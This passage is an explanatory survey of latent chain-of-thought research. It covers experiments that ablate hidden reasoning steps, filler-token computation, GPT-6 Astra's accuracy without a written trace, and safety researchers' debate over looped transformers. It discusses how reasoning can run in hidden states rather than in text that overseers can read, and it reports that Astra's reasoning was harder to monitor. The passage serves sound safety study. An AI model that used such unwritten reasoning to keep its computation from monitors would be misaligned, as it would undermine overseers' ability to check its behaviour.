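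*ReGuLaR* reports better accuracy and efficiency than earlier hidden-vector methods, and better results than written traces on some problems where the rendered reasoning includes pictures as well as text.

### Changing one hidden step at a time

Researchers can overwrite a hidden vector, although they can't edit it as they would a sentence. In *Dynamics within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) overwrote hidden vectors in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B, all with six hidden steps.

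#### Which steps matter

The researchers replaced one hidden step with zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10 to 20 percent or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10 percent. The effect also depended on which step they replaced, and in several models it was greatest for a middle step. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and stronger base models were less sensitive.

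The difference between the two tests fits the evidence on written traces, where answers depended on the steps more often for arithmetic problems than for easy recall questions. The absolute rates are harder to interpret, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally receives and might disrupt it for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Li and colleagues also tried average vectors and random noise on one model. The pattern across steps stayed similar, although the milder changes usually had smaller effects.

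The rates could also be too low. If two hidden steps contain the same intermediate result, removing one may not change the answer, because the model can still use the other. Repeated calculations in a written trace can look unused for the same reason. Li and colleagues changed only one step at a time, so they couldn't detect this redundancy.

They also stopped the model after each step and made it answer. On CommonsenseQA, most of the questions the model ever solved were solved within a few steps. On GSM8K, the number solved often kept rising until the sixth step. But a question counted as solved once the model answered it correctly, even if it later changed to a wrong answer. The number solved therefore can't fall, and some of the early rise on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, may come from lucky guesses.

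#### Influence that skips steps

To trace how one step affects another, Li and colleagues overwrote step t, stopped the model at a later step s, and measured how much the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens shifted. They did this for all 15 pairs of steps, then calculated the share of the total influence that was between adjacent steps. If every pair had equal influence, the share would be 5/15, or about 0.33.

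In models that wrote their steps out, the share of a step's effect that fell on the next step was at least 0.6. The share was much lower for hidden steps. In Coconut, early steps often had their strongest effect directly on the last step, while CODI's pattern varied more between models. Early steps can affect the last one directly because each hidden step can attend to all the earlier ones.

The comparison is slightly uneven. Overwriting a hidden step removes all of it, because the step is a single vector. A written step covers several tokens, but Li and colleagues represented it by the state of its last token alone, so overwriting that state leaves the rest of the sentence in place. This difference could change how far a step's influence seems to spread.

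#### Leaning early, committing late

The skipping could mean that the model picks an answer early and simply carries it forward. To check, Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA on which repeated sampling gave both answers. After each hidden step, they measured the model's support for yes and for no and recorded the smaller of the two:

score = min(p_yes, p_no)

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.1. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.45, which suggests that both answers are still candidates.

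They measured the support in two ways. When they scored "yes" and "no" as possible continuations, one answer dominated from the earliest steps. When they used a probe on the hidden states, both answers kept substantial support until the final step, where the score dropped. Li and colleagues conclude that the output favours an answer well before the internal representation settles on it.

Another possible explanation is that the probe couldn't extract information about the answer from the earlier states. Such a probe would assign 0.5 to each answer, which produces the highest possible score. One could distinguish between these explanations by changing the part of the vector that supposedly supports the losing answer and checking whether the model chooses that answer more often.

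### Meaningless tokens as room to compute

A model can do some reasoning without writing it out, even if it hasn't been trained to reason in hidden vectors. Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, give it room to compute in parallel, but their text carries no results forward, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. This limit probably explains why reasoning in hidden vectors beats pause tokens on GSM8K, where later calculations depend on earlier ones.

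Pfau and Merrill cite experiments in which two early chat models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. In December 2025, the post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT)* reported that filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45 to 51 percent.

A model's answer can depend on what it computes at filler tokens, such as dots. In an experiment on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, *Reading Between the Dots* copied the cached states at these tokens from one question's run into another's, which swapped the answers. The filler text was the same for every question, so it revealed nothing about the computation, and the information must have been in the hidden states. The paper also decoded some of the computation from those states.

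#### What frontier models solve without a trace

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, measures how much OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do when it has to answer immediately. The post uses 37 sets of questions and a prompt that tells the model to begin its reply with the final answer. Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

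| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

With 500 filler tokens, Astra's score on the competition problems rose by another 12.4 points. A thousand tokens helped no more than 500. But on a set of 106 numerical strategy questions, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14.2 points.

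The post also estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon was 3 minutes. The post puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

That estimate rests on the unusual assumption that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary tests, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours. The post adds these tests because Astra answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly on ten of the real ones, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. A curve fitted to the real data puts the horizon at 2.5 hours, and adding the imaginary tests brings it down to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the tests that Astra had nearly mastered gives 9 minutes instead. The raw scores are firmer evidence than any of these horizons, and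 they show a large improvement on most of the tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Such a network runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. If 32 layers run twice, a token passes through 64 layers of computation, but the model stores weights for only 32.

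Coconut passes its topmost hidden state to the next position, so the chain of hidden computation grows with every step. A looped transformer instead normally passes the state back through the same layers at the same position, then writes a token and starts again. A model that runs 32 layers four times can therefore do at most 128 layers of serial computation without going through the text, however long the trace becomes. As *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) puts it, no unbounded hidden state builds up along the trace.

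*recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out a possible exception in some looped designs, which share cached states between loops. The first loop at a new token could then read what the last loop produced at an earlier one. This could pass results from late layers back to early ones without going through the text, so the hidden chain could grow with the trace even if every token were filler. The public reports don't give enough detail about Astra's design to tell whether this applies to it.

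A looped transformer writes one token at a time and can write a trace like any other reasoning model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes a looped transformer as producing no text except the final answer, but this isn't a general property of the design. A looped model may need fewer written steps because it does more computation before each token, but the same is true of an ordinary model with more layers.

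#### A dial that someone could turn up

In reply to the report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The published statement doesn't give the number of loops, but the post on Astra's architecture gives a guess of three or four.

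The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the figure but argued that it left the main questions open. He suggested that the number of loops might be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up, perhaps after a little extra training. He also asked whether Astra can do an unusual amount of reasoning without writing it down, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth in future models. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, shared the worry that OpenAI had started a race towards increasingly recurrent models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry standard.

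Looping differs from building a deeper network because the number of loops can change after training, while an ordinary transformer's number of layers is fixed. A looped model can do most of its training with few loops to save compute, and then run with more. Huginn, an experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 when answering.

So far, larger models have used fewer loops. In an AI-written literature survey included in the architecture post, Ouro uses four loops and Loopie, the largest model at 20 billion parameters, uses two. In some designs, performance became unstable with more loops. If that also holds for models of Astra's size, adding loops would gain little, but nobody outside the companies has shown whether it does.

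Doubling a model's depth may also more than double the length of task it can do without a trace. The architecture post cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double that length. At that rate, twice the layers would multiply it by about six, since 1.3^2.64 ≈ 2 and 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2. The post gives the exact figure with low confidence and says extra loops would probably help less than extra layers. Geoffrey Irving makes the related argument, from circuit theory, that a limit on depth has to be very low before it restricts much of what a network can compute.

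Astra's results without a trace fit Greenblatt's concern about unwritten reasoning, but they don't show that looping is responsible. Astra also differs from GPT-5.5 in its training and probably in its size, and separating these causes would require testing the same model with different numbers of loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in the company's tests than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes.
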